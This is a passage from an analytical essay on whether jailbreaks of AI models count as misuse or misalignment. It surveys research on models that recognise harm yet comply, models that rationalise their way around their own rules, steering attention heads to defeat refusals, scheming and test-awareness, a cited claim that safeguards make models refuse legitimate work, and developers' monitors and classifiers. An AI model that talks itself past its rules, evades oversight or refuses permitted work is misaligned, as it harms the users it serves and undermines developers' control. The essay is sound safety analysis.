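The table simplifies the cases. The model in the running example didn't strictly know that the man was lying; it judged his claim not credible, which is a matter of degree. It did know that he had offered no sign of permission, and that is enough if the developer's rule is to refuse without one. A case can also move from the right-hand column to the left when someone builds a better probe, even though the model hasn't changed.

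Some models talk themselves into believing the user. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in written reasoning, calls this "intent rationalization": the model adopts a charitable view of who is asking and uses it to justify helping. This differs from honestly wondering who the user might be, because the model starts from a conclusion, and from being deceived, because the model makes up the story itself. By Google's account, a model that persuades itself belongs in the left-hand column, next to the trading model that believed it was innocent. A case in which the user supplies part of a false story and the model invents the rest would be much harder to place.

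A low refusal rate doesn't show whether a failure belongs under misuse or misalignment. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models responded safely to 100% of harmful requests when the requests were explicit and had no surrounding text. When models had to combine pieces of information to infer the harmful aim, the average rate of safe responses fell to between 52% and 60%, depending on the kind of inference, and it fell further in long documents. Some of those models may have missed the aim, while others may have inferred it and helped, which is a different failure and would go to a different team.

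### Evidence that models recognise the harm

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for signs that it recognizes harmful requests. They recorded its internal state at the end of the user's instruction and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction. They then compared these states across four groups of plain requests: harmful and accepted, harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, and harmless and refused.

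At the end of the instruction, the model's internal states grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept looked like the harmful requests it refused. Later, at the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse, and the same request looked like the harmless ones. The model therefore seemed to detect harm first and determine its response separately. In Llama 2, the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal barely overlapped, with a similarity of about 0.1, according to conference slides by Zhao and colleagues.

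The next experiment is more convincing because it intervenes on the model. Zhao and colleagues gave the model a harmless request and asked it whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's internal state along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This suggests that the harmfulness signal affects the model's judgement, which an accurate probe alone can't show.

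Their results on actual jailbreaks are weaker. All the jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. The slides omit this limit and state that models identify jailbreak prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse. The more cautious claim fits the measurements better. Still, in one model, Qwen2, a detector built on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model made for the purpose.

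*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) supports the same view. It examined attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. Jailbreaks suppressed some safety-related heads, but others still carried a signal of harm. Intervening on eight of the suppressible heads raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 0% to over 95%. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards.

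A simpler method is to ask the model. Yong and Bach asked the same retrained models to classify each harmful request from their experiment as safe or unsafe. The models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, though they had complied with most of them. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered open-weight models in three ways until each complied with nearly everything. They then asked the models whether a request broke safety policy and how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, which is closer to asking what the developer wants. The models altered by reinforcement learning still judged the requests much as the original models did, while those trained to imitate harmful answers largely lost that judgement.

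Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen fell from 5.0 to 1.0, so its judgement of harm could evidently still guide its answers. They call the effect on the imitation-trained models negligible, which is true of Qwen (4.8 to 4.1) but not of Llama, whose score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly below the final score of Llama's reinforcement-learning version. All of these attacks changed the model's weights, so they aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense, but they do show that a model can comply fully with harmful requests whether or not its judgement of harm is intact.

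### Models that argue with their own rules

A model that reasons in writing can recognise the harm in a request at the start and no longer recognise it by the end. Yong and Bach tested whether sentences that excuse the request cause this. When a model wrote such a sentence, they had the model regenerate it until the excuse was gone, keeping the earlier reasoning the same. The original sentences lowered the model's internal measure of harm by 2.9 points on average and raised its measure of compliance by 3.1. The replacements barely changed either measure. When they artificially restored the harm measure after an excuse, the model refused more often.

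This can support either side, but the misalignment reading is more persuasive here than for most jailbreaks. Google's definition counts a false belief that comes from inside the system, even if, as a critic could argue, the model no longer knows it is causing harm by the time it answers. These excuses accounted for only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so there were other causes too.

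Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closer to showing that a model knows what its developer wants. They trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering disguised harmful requests. After 60 steps, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without the constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were similar. But before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't cover the request. One reasoned that a shiv is "just a small weapon". The plain model argued like this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often seemed to treat the request as a routine problem.

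It would be odd for a model to sincerely misread the rules in nine out of ten harmful answers, always in favour of the answer that earned the reward, though any one argument that a rule doesn't apply could be an honest mistake. Teaching the model its developer's rules didn't prevent the harmful answers, but it turned many of them from unthinking compliance into compliance with an excuse. Better alignment training could therefore lead to more jailbreaks being classified as misalignment without making jailbreaks less common.

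### Successful jailbreaks may be the ones the model misses

Most of this evidence concerns plain requests, altered models, or jailbreaks in general. But the jailbreaks that matter are the ones that work, and these may work because the model does not recognize the request as harmful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) was early to suggest that some jailbreaks prevent refusal by reducing the model's perception of harm.

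Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a model's recognition of harm affects whether a jailbreak succeeds. They disguised 100 harmful requests and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. The disguises raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. They also trained a score on the model's internal attention patterns, and it separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. Among the disguised requests, however, the 27 that succeeded generally had lower harm scores than the 73 that failed. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher score only 22% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if recognition made no difference to the outcome.

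The successful attacks also scored low in absolute terms. Only 4 of the 27 exceeded a threshold that about 6% of harmless prompts also exceeded. By this measure, the model didn't recognise the harm in most of the successful jailbreaks, and those cases belong under misuse alone. Luo and colleagues found the same reversal in three target models, across seven families of attack and with two independent judges of what counted as harmful.

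This is the most serious problem for the fourth step of the argument. It suggests that averages over all attempted jailbreaks overstate what models know during the successful ones, though it doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues, who claimed only that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal strong. A low score could also mean that the measurement missed something. Luo and colleagues trained a second score on the same internal data to predict success, and it ranked successes above failures 93% of the time. So the model's internals contain information about whether an attack will work. That isn't the same as recognising harm, and it would count as knowledge only on the very broad reading of "intrinsic reason" under which nearly every jailbreak is misalignment.

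The answer also depends on the kind of jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared three well-known kinds of attack on models of similar size. One suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Another suppressed the harm signal, although the refusal signal was active. The third suppressed both, so the prompt looked almost harmless. Only the first clearly fits the picture of a model that knows a request is harmful and helps anyway, at least after it has read the request but before it replies.

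Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returned after the model had committed to answering, strongly for two of the attacks and more weakly for the one that had suppressed both signals. If a model recognises partway through that it is writing instructions for a crime and continues, it is knowingly causing harm from then on. But the researchers defined this later signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the subject of the text rather than a judgement about whether to write it. Their defence trains the model to connect recognition with refusal both before and during the answer. It cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its former level on two models, which is some evidence that the connection was missing.

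### Compliance and wider misalignment

Suppose a model did recognise the harm and helped anyway. Alignment teams would care most if this were a sign of a broader problem, such as hostility to people or a willingness to deceive, but the evidence mostly suggests that it isn't.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained some models to write insecure code without warning the user. Those models began to give hostile or dangerous answers to innocent questions unrelated to code. Other models, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted far more of them than the insecure-code models did but showed much less of this wider change. The comparison suggests that doing what bad users want is a distinct failure from behaving badly towards everyone.

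OpenAI's experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) support the distinction, because being willing to answer anything evidently wasn't enough to give a model bad aims. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests scored 7% on the researchers' measure of misalignment. The score came from bad behaviour in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general misalignment. Further training on incorrect answers then made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as models that had learned to refuse and were given the same training.

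These results weaken the practical case for the label. If compliance and broad misalignment are separate, a count of successful jailbreaks is weak evidence about whether a model would lie to its developer or sabotage its work. The results apply to jailbreaks only indirectly, because a model trained to answer everything is doing what its most recent trainers wanted, whereas a jailbroken model goes against training that is still in place. They also don't affect the definitional argument, which doesn't depend on a jailbroken model being hostile.

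The separation isn't complete either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a broadly misaligned model with the original model before safety training, and found that the two gave similarly high probabilities to the words of a harmful answer. Broad misalignment may therefore be partly a loss of safety training and not new aims, which would make it similar in part to a failure to refuse. Khursheed and colleagues also cite work in which training a model not to refuse was enough to produce emergent misalignment, contrary to what Betley's comparison suggests. Since some ways of making a model compliant seem to change its character and others don't, a developer that finds a model knowingly complies with harmful requests has to test separately for the wider change.

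## The case for filing jailbreaks under both

A developer can file the fake tester's jailbreak under both misuse and misalignment, and ask different questions under each. Under misuse, staff would ask how much effort he needed to get the help and whether anything would have stopped him from using it. Under misalignment, they would ask why the model helped after it had rejected his story, and where else it would do the same.

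The main argument for asking both questions is that the answers can differ. Suppose a filter had blocked the model's answer before it reached him. The misuse defences would have worked, and a test that counts only the harmful answers that get through would record a success. But the model would still have been willing to help, as it would be in a product without the filter. In the case of the forged letter of permission, the misuse defences failed, but there may be nothing wrong with what the deceived model was trying to do.

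OpenAI and Anthropic come closest in practice to filing jailbreaks under both misuse and misalignment, OpenAI in its safety framework and Anthropic in the system cards it publishes with its models.

### OpenAI's two lists

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI considers two main ways this could happen and lists separate safeguards for each. A malicious user could cause the harm with the model's help, or a misaligned model could cause it autonomously.

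Google DeepMind draws a slightly different distinction, based on who has the bad intent and what the model knows, while OpenAI looks at who carries out the harm. Neither of OpenAI's lists depends on whether the model recognised a request as harmful.

The lists consist of claims that OpenAI could make to argue that a risk is low enough, each with example safeguards and tests. There are three claims about malicious users:

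- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, monitors catch the user before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get the model won't use it to cause this harm.

Jailbreaks appear by name under the first two. For robustness, OpenAI suggests evidence from red teaming that measures attackers' success relative to their resources, public jailbreak bounties, benchmarks, and counts of the jailbreaks found in earlier releases. For monitoring, it suggests measuring how long staff take to patch a newly discovered jailbreak.

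For a misaligned model, OpenAI could claim that the model can't act autonomously, that it applies human values in unfamiliar situations, or that it follows instructions that rule out severe harm. OpenAI could also claim that overseers would detect and stop harmful actions, or that the surrounding system gives the model no way to take them. This list covers jailbreaks, although the word doesn't appear in it.

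The clearest sign is that OpenAI introduces the list as covering models that carry out severe harm autonomously, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary". A jailbroken agent fits the second description, so the list is broader than its heading, which refers to a misaligned model. Suppose the fake tester gives the model control of a computer and has it run the intrusion itself. If the damage were severe enough, both lists would apply, even if the model had believed everything he said.

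The tests overlap too. To check that a model applies human values, OpenAI suggests having red-teamers build test environments and write "adversarial requests". It would treat harmful actions in response as evidence of misalignment. Many such requests would be jailbreaks, so the same results could go on both lists, as weaknesses in robustness and in the model's values.

The claim about following instructions is more awkward, because the fake tester's model did follow his instructions and so, on a naive reading, passed. OpenAI avoids this result by also requiring the model to avoid harm. It also lists the instruction hierarchy, the training that teaches a model whose instructions prevail in a conflict, as a safeguard against misalignment. A user who talks a model out of its developer's rules has overridden that hierarchy, so the safeguard is also a defence against jailbreaks.

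Some safeguards appear in both lists. One is activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs. OpenAI suggests using it both to stop the model from giving dangerous help and to control deception. Another is automated monitoring that passes suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI also says that the robustness and usage-monitoring safeguards can support its misalignment claims, because they limit a misaligned model's use of "its own or another model's capabilities". The other model matters because a misaligned AI could behave like a malicious user, for example by trying to jailbreak a second model to get help with something it can't do alone. OpenAI doesn't say the same about trust-based access, presumably because checking a customer's identity does little about a model that the developer itself is running.

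### When each list applies

A jailbreak that is relevant to both lists doesn't always trigger work under both. OpenAI sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas, and the requirements at the High level vary considerably.

In biology and chemistry, a High model needs safeguards against misuse before external release. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside OpenAI. In AI self-improvement, the table of requirements lists only security controls. So a jailbreak that produced help with a pathogen would raise questions about misuse, while one that produced help with a cyberattack would involve a model that OpenAI also had to examine for misalignment. This difference comes from OpenAI's view that a skilled hacking model could break out of the company's own controls, not from anything about the model's willingness.

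A second route to the misalignment list is through OpenAI's research on "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a major cyberattack over many steps without human direction. OpenAI might respond by requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any of the three areas, which would also cover the pathogen case. But it describes this as a potential response in a research category, which is a weaker commitment than the requirements for High models.

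OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its approach at the Critical level would have to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models. It hadn't yet specified the safeguards, and said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had. This became a practical issue in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The announcement discusses "Robustness against cyber abuse" and "Alignment & monitoring" in separate parts, so OpenAI kept the two headings even for a model at its highest threshold.

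The separate lists may not survive the framework's next revision. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version because it considered the original obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The lists are hard to keep separate for such systems, since a jailbroken one could carry out the whole break-in itself.

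### Filing by stage of release

OpenAI's more recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), puts misuse and misalignment under one heading. It follows a model through research, internal use and external release. The heading for internal use mentions testing alignment and monitoring behaviour, while the one for external release is "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale".

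According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI tests whether a model follows intended behaviour, and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, before employees use it outside the research environment. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. This order makes sense for jailbreaks because a model can misbehave before it has any customers, whereas someone posing as a tester can't reach it until OpenAI releases it.

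Evidence from one stage carries over to the next, which supports filing jailbreaks under both labels. If an employee's messages led the model to help with an intrusion it had identified as unauthorised, an alert could reach reviewers before a criminal had tried anything. The reviewers could treat the alert both as a warning about the model's behaviour and as a reason to test its misuse protections harder. A single review at each stage allows one group to see both implications, which might not happen if they were covered in separate chapters.

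But jailbreaks are only a small part of this account. OpenAI wrote it after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain OpenAI's most capable systems. Most of the measures EconoTimes describes are meant to keep a model from acting on its own, such as cutting off its internet access or stopping its output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. They would do little to stop a customer with legitimate access from jailbreaking the model with a false story.

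The overlap between misuse and misalignment is hard to avoid with OpenAI's newest models. EconoTimes has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both have Critical ratings for cybersecurity and High ratings for biology and chemistry. OpenAI already has to defend both models against malicious users and check them for misalignment, so a jailbreak of either one is relevant to both tasks.

### One model in two products

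Anthropic goes further than OpenAI in one respect, because it explicitly counts helping a bad user as misalignment. In June 2026, when it announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the results of an automated alignment assessment and gave deception and "cooperation with misuse of the model by a user" as examples of misaligned actions. The model in the fake tester example cooperated with misuse. The full results of the assessment are in the sixth chapter of the system card.

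Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 puts refusal tests under a different heading, in a chapter called "Safeguards and harmlessness". The chapter opens with tests of single harmful requests, and of harmless ones to check that the model doesn't refuse too much. An update on alignment risk is two chapters earlier, next to the evaluations of what the model can do. Someone who wanted to know how Claude would treat the fake tester would have to read both the refusal results and the alignment assessment, and might get two different impressions.

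Anthropic's way of releasing its top models provides a good reason to file jailbreaks under both misuse and misalignment, even if doing so could look like duplication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

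For the earlier pair, Anthropic reported the alignment result for Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference would not work for jailbreaks, because Fable's additional safeguards might stop an input that gets Mythos to help with an intrusion. Willingness to help depends mostly on the model, but the product's safeguards also affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. A developer that filed jailbreaks only under misuse could report that Fable is well defended without mentioning that its underlying model would have helped. If it filed them only under misalignment, it would report the same result for both products, although Mythos is much easier to misuse.

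"Cooperation" suggests a willing participant, but a model that believes a forged letter also cooperates with misuse, in the sense that it does what the criminal wants. Unless the graders check whether the model recognised the misuse, an alignment assessment could mistake a model that was fooled for one with bad values.

Anthropic's safety framework gives less guidance than its system cards on where a jailbreak belongs. Version 3.4 of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Its main headings cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, and none of them mentions misuse or misalignment. The first version of the policy was closer to Google's framework. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, it defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic committed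 to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, the safety levels appear in the headings only as an appendix of notes, while the Risk Reports have a long chapter with rules on their contents and on outside review. How jailbreaks are sorted therefore depends on how Anthropic writes each report.

### The headings compared

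The table compares these documents with Google DeepMind's framework, which keeps jailbreaks under misuse. Only Anthropic's announcement classifies willing help as misalignment outright. The entries for OpenAI in that column are inferences from the tests and headings described above.

| Document | Heading for jailbreak resistance | Heading for willing compliance | What triggers the work |
|---|---|---|---|
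| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Malicious users: "Robustness" | Misaligned model: "Value Alignment" | High or Critical capability, with different requirements in each area |
| OpenAI's November 2026 account | External deployment: misuse | Internal and external deployment: alignment | A model's move to the next stage |
| Anthropic's system cards | "Safeguards and harmlessness" (Sonnet 5) | Alignment assessment (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | The release of a model |
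| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No main heading | No main heading | The timetable for Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Misuse | None; propensity counts only under misalignment | A tracked or critical capability level |

The last column is probably the most important for the people doing the work. A heading tied to a capability threshold can stay empty for years if the model is never dangerous enough, while one tied to a release comes up with every release. The fake tester broke into one firm's network, which is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so neither of the framework's lists would require any work on his case. OpenAI notes that its wider safety measures address many lesser harms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also commits the company to start mitigating when harms begin to surface, and gives as examples both help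 for malicious users and a model that deceives its operator. Still, ordinary jailbreaks fit better in a system card than in a framework for catastrophes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It describes how the company assesses and mitigates "systemic risks" from models covered by the EU's AI Act, and how it protects those models from cyberattack. The summary overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI uses both, partly because its own practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI therefore has to keep its treatment of jailbreaks consistent across the two frameworks. If it decided that knowing compliance needed its own safeguards, it would have to check that both reflected the change.

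### Two headings and no owner

The danger of filing jailbreaks under both is that the people writing each chapter will assume the other chapter deals with them. This could happen under OpenAI's framework without anyone being careless, because the claims in each list are alternatives. OpenAI has to cover every plausible route to severe harm, but only with "one or more" of those claims.

If a model resists jailbreaks poorly, the staff who write the misuse case can argue that monitoring makes up for it, since they expect to catch attackers in time. The staff who write the misalignment case may also find that the model sometimes helps with requests it has recognised as harmful, and argue that oversight makes up for that because a monitor would catch the harmful actions. Each argument is reasonable alone, but both may depend on the same monitor, which OpenAI's framework allows. An attacker who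 got past that monitor would defeat both arguments. Neither group would have had to find out why the model helps with requests it has recognised as harmful.

This is an inference from how the lists work, and there is no public evidence that it has happened at OpenAI. The company also has a partial defence. Staff must compile a Safeguards Report that identifies each way severe harm could occur and the safeguards against it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, then judges whether those safeguards are sufficient. If the panel reads both cases together, it can notice that they rely on the same monitor. But it reviews planned releases, and the framework doesn't make it responsible for following up individual jailbreaks.

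The panel's standard is also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that both lists require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without making clear how much assurance is enough. This matters more for double filing than for either label alone, because the second heading is meant to force work that the first would have missed, and such a vague standard doesn't force much.

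Anthropic's approach has a different weakness. It reports an overall level of misaligned behaviour, of which cooperation with misuse is only one part. If a new model deceived people less often but helped criminals more often, the overall level might not change. The experiments on emergent misalignment described earlier suggest that the two failures are fairly separate, so a combined figure isn't a good guide to either. A separate figure for cooperation with misuse would solve this, preferably one that excludes cases where the model was deceived into helping.

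Double filing can also make an honest developer look worse than its rivals. Suppose two companies have identical models, but one counts knowing compliance as misalignment while the other counts every jailbreak as misuse. The first company's model will appear less trustworthy, because customers and journalists are unlikely to read the definitions. Without a shared convention, a company has some incentive to file jailbreaks under whichever label hurts its reputation least.

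Filing jailbreaks under both headings also takes more work. A safeguards team can patch a jailbreak without knowing whether the model recognised the harm, but answering the alignment question requires someone to read the model's reasoning or examine its internal state. Attackers produce jailbreaks far too quickly for anyone to do this every time. A developer could instead investigate a sample, chosen by type of attack, and look harder at any type where the model often recognised the harm. That would keep most of the benefit of the second heading, since a model's reasons for giving in are unlikely to differ in every transcript.

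Filing a jailbreak under both labels records what happened better than either label alone, but it assigns work less well than a single label unless the developer also names an owner. The safeguards team is the natural owner of the fake tester's case because it has to close an account and block an attack that same day. It could then send the transcript to the alignment team, ask whether the model knew what it was helping with, and keep the case open until it gets an answer.

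## Who builds the defences, and whether one defence serves both teams

Whether the fake tester's jailbreak is labelled misuse or misalignment could affect which defences a developer pays for, if a defence can stop him without reducing the model's tendency to help him. The label would hardly matter if one defence did both. The main defences differ a lot in how much they reduce that tendency.

### Adversarial training

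The plan by Shah and colleagues includes adversarial training in both its misuse and misalignment halves, and the procedure is much the same in each. Staff or an automated system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, a judge identifies the bad answers, and further training makes such answers less likely.

The two searches look for different things, though. A red team testing for misuse looks for text that a hostile stranger might send, while one testing for misalignment looks for situations unlike the model's training in which it might behave badly, whether or not anyone is attacking it. A red team that only imitates attackers wouldn't find one of the plan's examples, a coding agent that takes more harmful shortcuts once its overseers give it more permissions and less supervision.

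Judging a model's answers is also harder when the concern is misalignment. A judge can usually tell that an answer contains help with a break-in, but a misaligned model might give a wrong answer that looks right even to an expert. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI systems to help the human judge, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work. A team that only wants to stop jailbreaks needs this help less.

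The model had already recognised that the fake tester's story was false, so training on that transcript would mainly have to teach it to act on what it had recognised. Chua and colleagues designed their defence to do this by tying recognition of harm to refusal. But the model accepted the forged letter of permission as real, so training on that transcript would have to make it more suspicious, and it might then refuse genuine testers. A developer that mixes the two kinds of transcript won't know whether the model has learned to act on what it recognises or to be more suspicious.

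The jailbreaks that succeed most often aren't necessarily the most useful for improving defences. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten kinds of attack on the small model Llama-3-8B by success rate and by how much examples of each improved the model's defences. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.215, where 1 is perfect agreement. Role-play attacks never worked on the undefended model but supplied the second most useful examples, while the most successful kind of attack ranked seventh for usefulness. For this comparison, the paper put the examples in the model's prompt instead of retraining the model on them, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training.

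They also propose a way to divide the credit when a defender uses several attacks together. If v(S) is the safety a defender gets from a set of attacks S, then adding attack *i* improves safety by v(S with *i*) − v(S). The credit for *i*, which economists call its Shapley value, is this improvement averaged over every order in which the defender could add the attacks. Two attacks that expose the same weakness share the credit, so a safeguards team with a limited budget would want attacks that expose different weaknesses.

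The two uses of adversarial training call for different training data. A safeguards team would naturally train on jailbreaks that a monitor has caught. But Shah and colleagues warn that training a model against its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. An alignment team might therefore want to keep some of those transcripts out of training and use them only for tests.

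### Reasoning over written rules

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the rules from the answers people prefer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, teaches the rules directly. OpenAI first gives a model a request along with the relevant safety policy and has it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which can also see the policy, selects the best examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second model scores the answers without seeing the reasoning, so training doesn't reward the model for faking it.

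This method is unusually well suited to preventing knowing compliance, because it puts the rule into the model's reasoning just before the model decides whether to comply. Ideally, a model trained this way would recall that an unsupported claim of permission isn't enough, and refuse the fake tester. The method can also help against jailbreaks that disguise a request, since the model has time to work out what the user wants. It does little when the model applies the right rule but is fooled by a convincing forgery.

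Deliberative alignment can also serve the alignment team if the model is trained on different rules. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, used it to teach models rules against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't share. Covert actions in their tests fell about thirtyfold, though part of the drop may have come from the models recognising more often that they were being tested. Deliberative alignment is still probably the best candidate for a defence that both teams could use, with one team writing rules about users and the other about the model's own conduct.

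A model can know a rule and not follow it. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained on a constitution usually argued their way around it before giving a harmful answer. Those written arguments would still help an alignment team, because they show which rule the model bent and how.

### Filters outside the model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules, but Anthropic uses them to train filters that are separate from the main model. The rules list what is allowed, such as ordinary chemistry questions, and what is forbidden, such as help with nerve agents. A language model turns the rules into many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. One filter reads the request, and another reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new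 examples without retraining the main model. The newest version, Constitutional Classifiers++, considers each answer together with the request, since an answer may look harmless on its own.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic on how the filters worked when Fable 5 launched. If they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and Anthropic told the user. The fake tester would then have had to persuade Opus, so refusal training would still matter. The filter would hinder his jailbreak without changing Fable's willingness to help, and nobody would find out whether Fable would have helped him.

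Anthropic introduced its strongest protections explicitly to prevent misuse. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. The standard set seven criteria and required the company to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model's abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's evidence was mostly about attackers, and included red-teaming, a bug bounty, tests of how well staff responded to new jailbreaks, and a trial of how much help a recently discovered jailbreak gave.

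Filters can also guard against a misaligned model. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists "blocking classifiers" among the protections for models that Anthropic's own staff use, along with sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and reviews of proposed code changes. Anthropic therefore has filters for both misuse and misalignment, but one filter couldn't easily do both jobs, because instructions for a weapon have a recognisable subject, while sabotage by a coding model might look like an ordinary mistake.

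Some people think misuse defences make misalignment worse. simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that*, argues that training a model to withstand relentless manipulation makes it paranoid about anything near the forbidden subjects, even when users have honest aims. The argument followed an incident in which a model effectively refused to obey simeon_c's co-founder. simeon_c proposes removing most cybersecurity safeguards and, for biology, keeping the external classifiers but removing the safeguards trained into the model.

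This would be a serious problem for any plan to rely on one defence for both teams, but so far it is a hypothesis drawn mainly from one incident. simeon_c suggests a sensible test: give models a series of tasks ranging from ordinary work to work close to cybersecurity, and see whether misaligned behaviour increases as the tasks get closer to cybersecurity. Another test would compare models with different combinations of trained safeguards and filters. simeon_c suspects that filters alone might cause some of the paranoia, because a triggered filter ends the agent's run. If that's right, moving defences outside the model wouldn't fully solve the problem.

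### Watching accounts

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team describes some results of account monitoring through case studies from December 2025 to August 2026. The monitoring caught suspected state-backed hackers, spyware sellers and fraudsters running fake dating apps, among others. The team disrupted these operations and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

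Only one of the cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos, the most capable Claude models. That might mean the extra protections on Fable were working, but Fable 5 had only been out since June, and Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than a representative sample.

Monitoring requires records, but some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a product for these customers that entered public testing in November. The product looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

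Monitoring might get the fake tester banned after his third attempt, but he would keep whatever the model had already told him, and the model would be no less likely to help the next person. Monitoring also wouldn't easily expose a model with bad aims of its own, since the harm would be spread over the accounts of innocent customers. For that case, Shah and colleagues suggest treating the model like an employee who might be disloyal, with logs, audits and limits on what it can access. The techniques are similar, but staff have to sort the records differently because they are looking for misbehaviour by the model rather than by a customer.

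### Self-assessment

In October 2026, Anthropic's Safeguards staff published a method that mixes these approaches. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude review each conversation for misuse right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment, and Claude produces five things:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
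- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

Zhang and colleagues compared these assessments with those of a stronger classifier, a model working from detailed instructions. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations the classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high-priority. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier rather than the share of all misuse that self-assessment finds, since it leaves out any misuse that both models miss.

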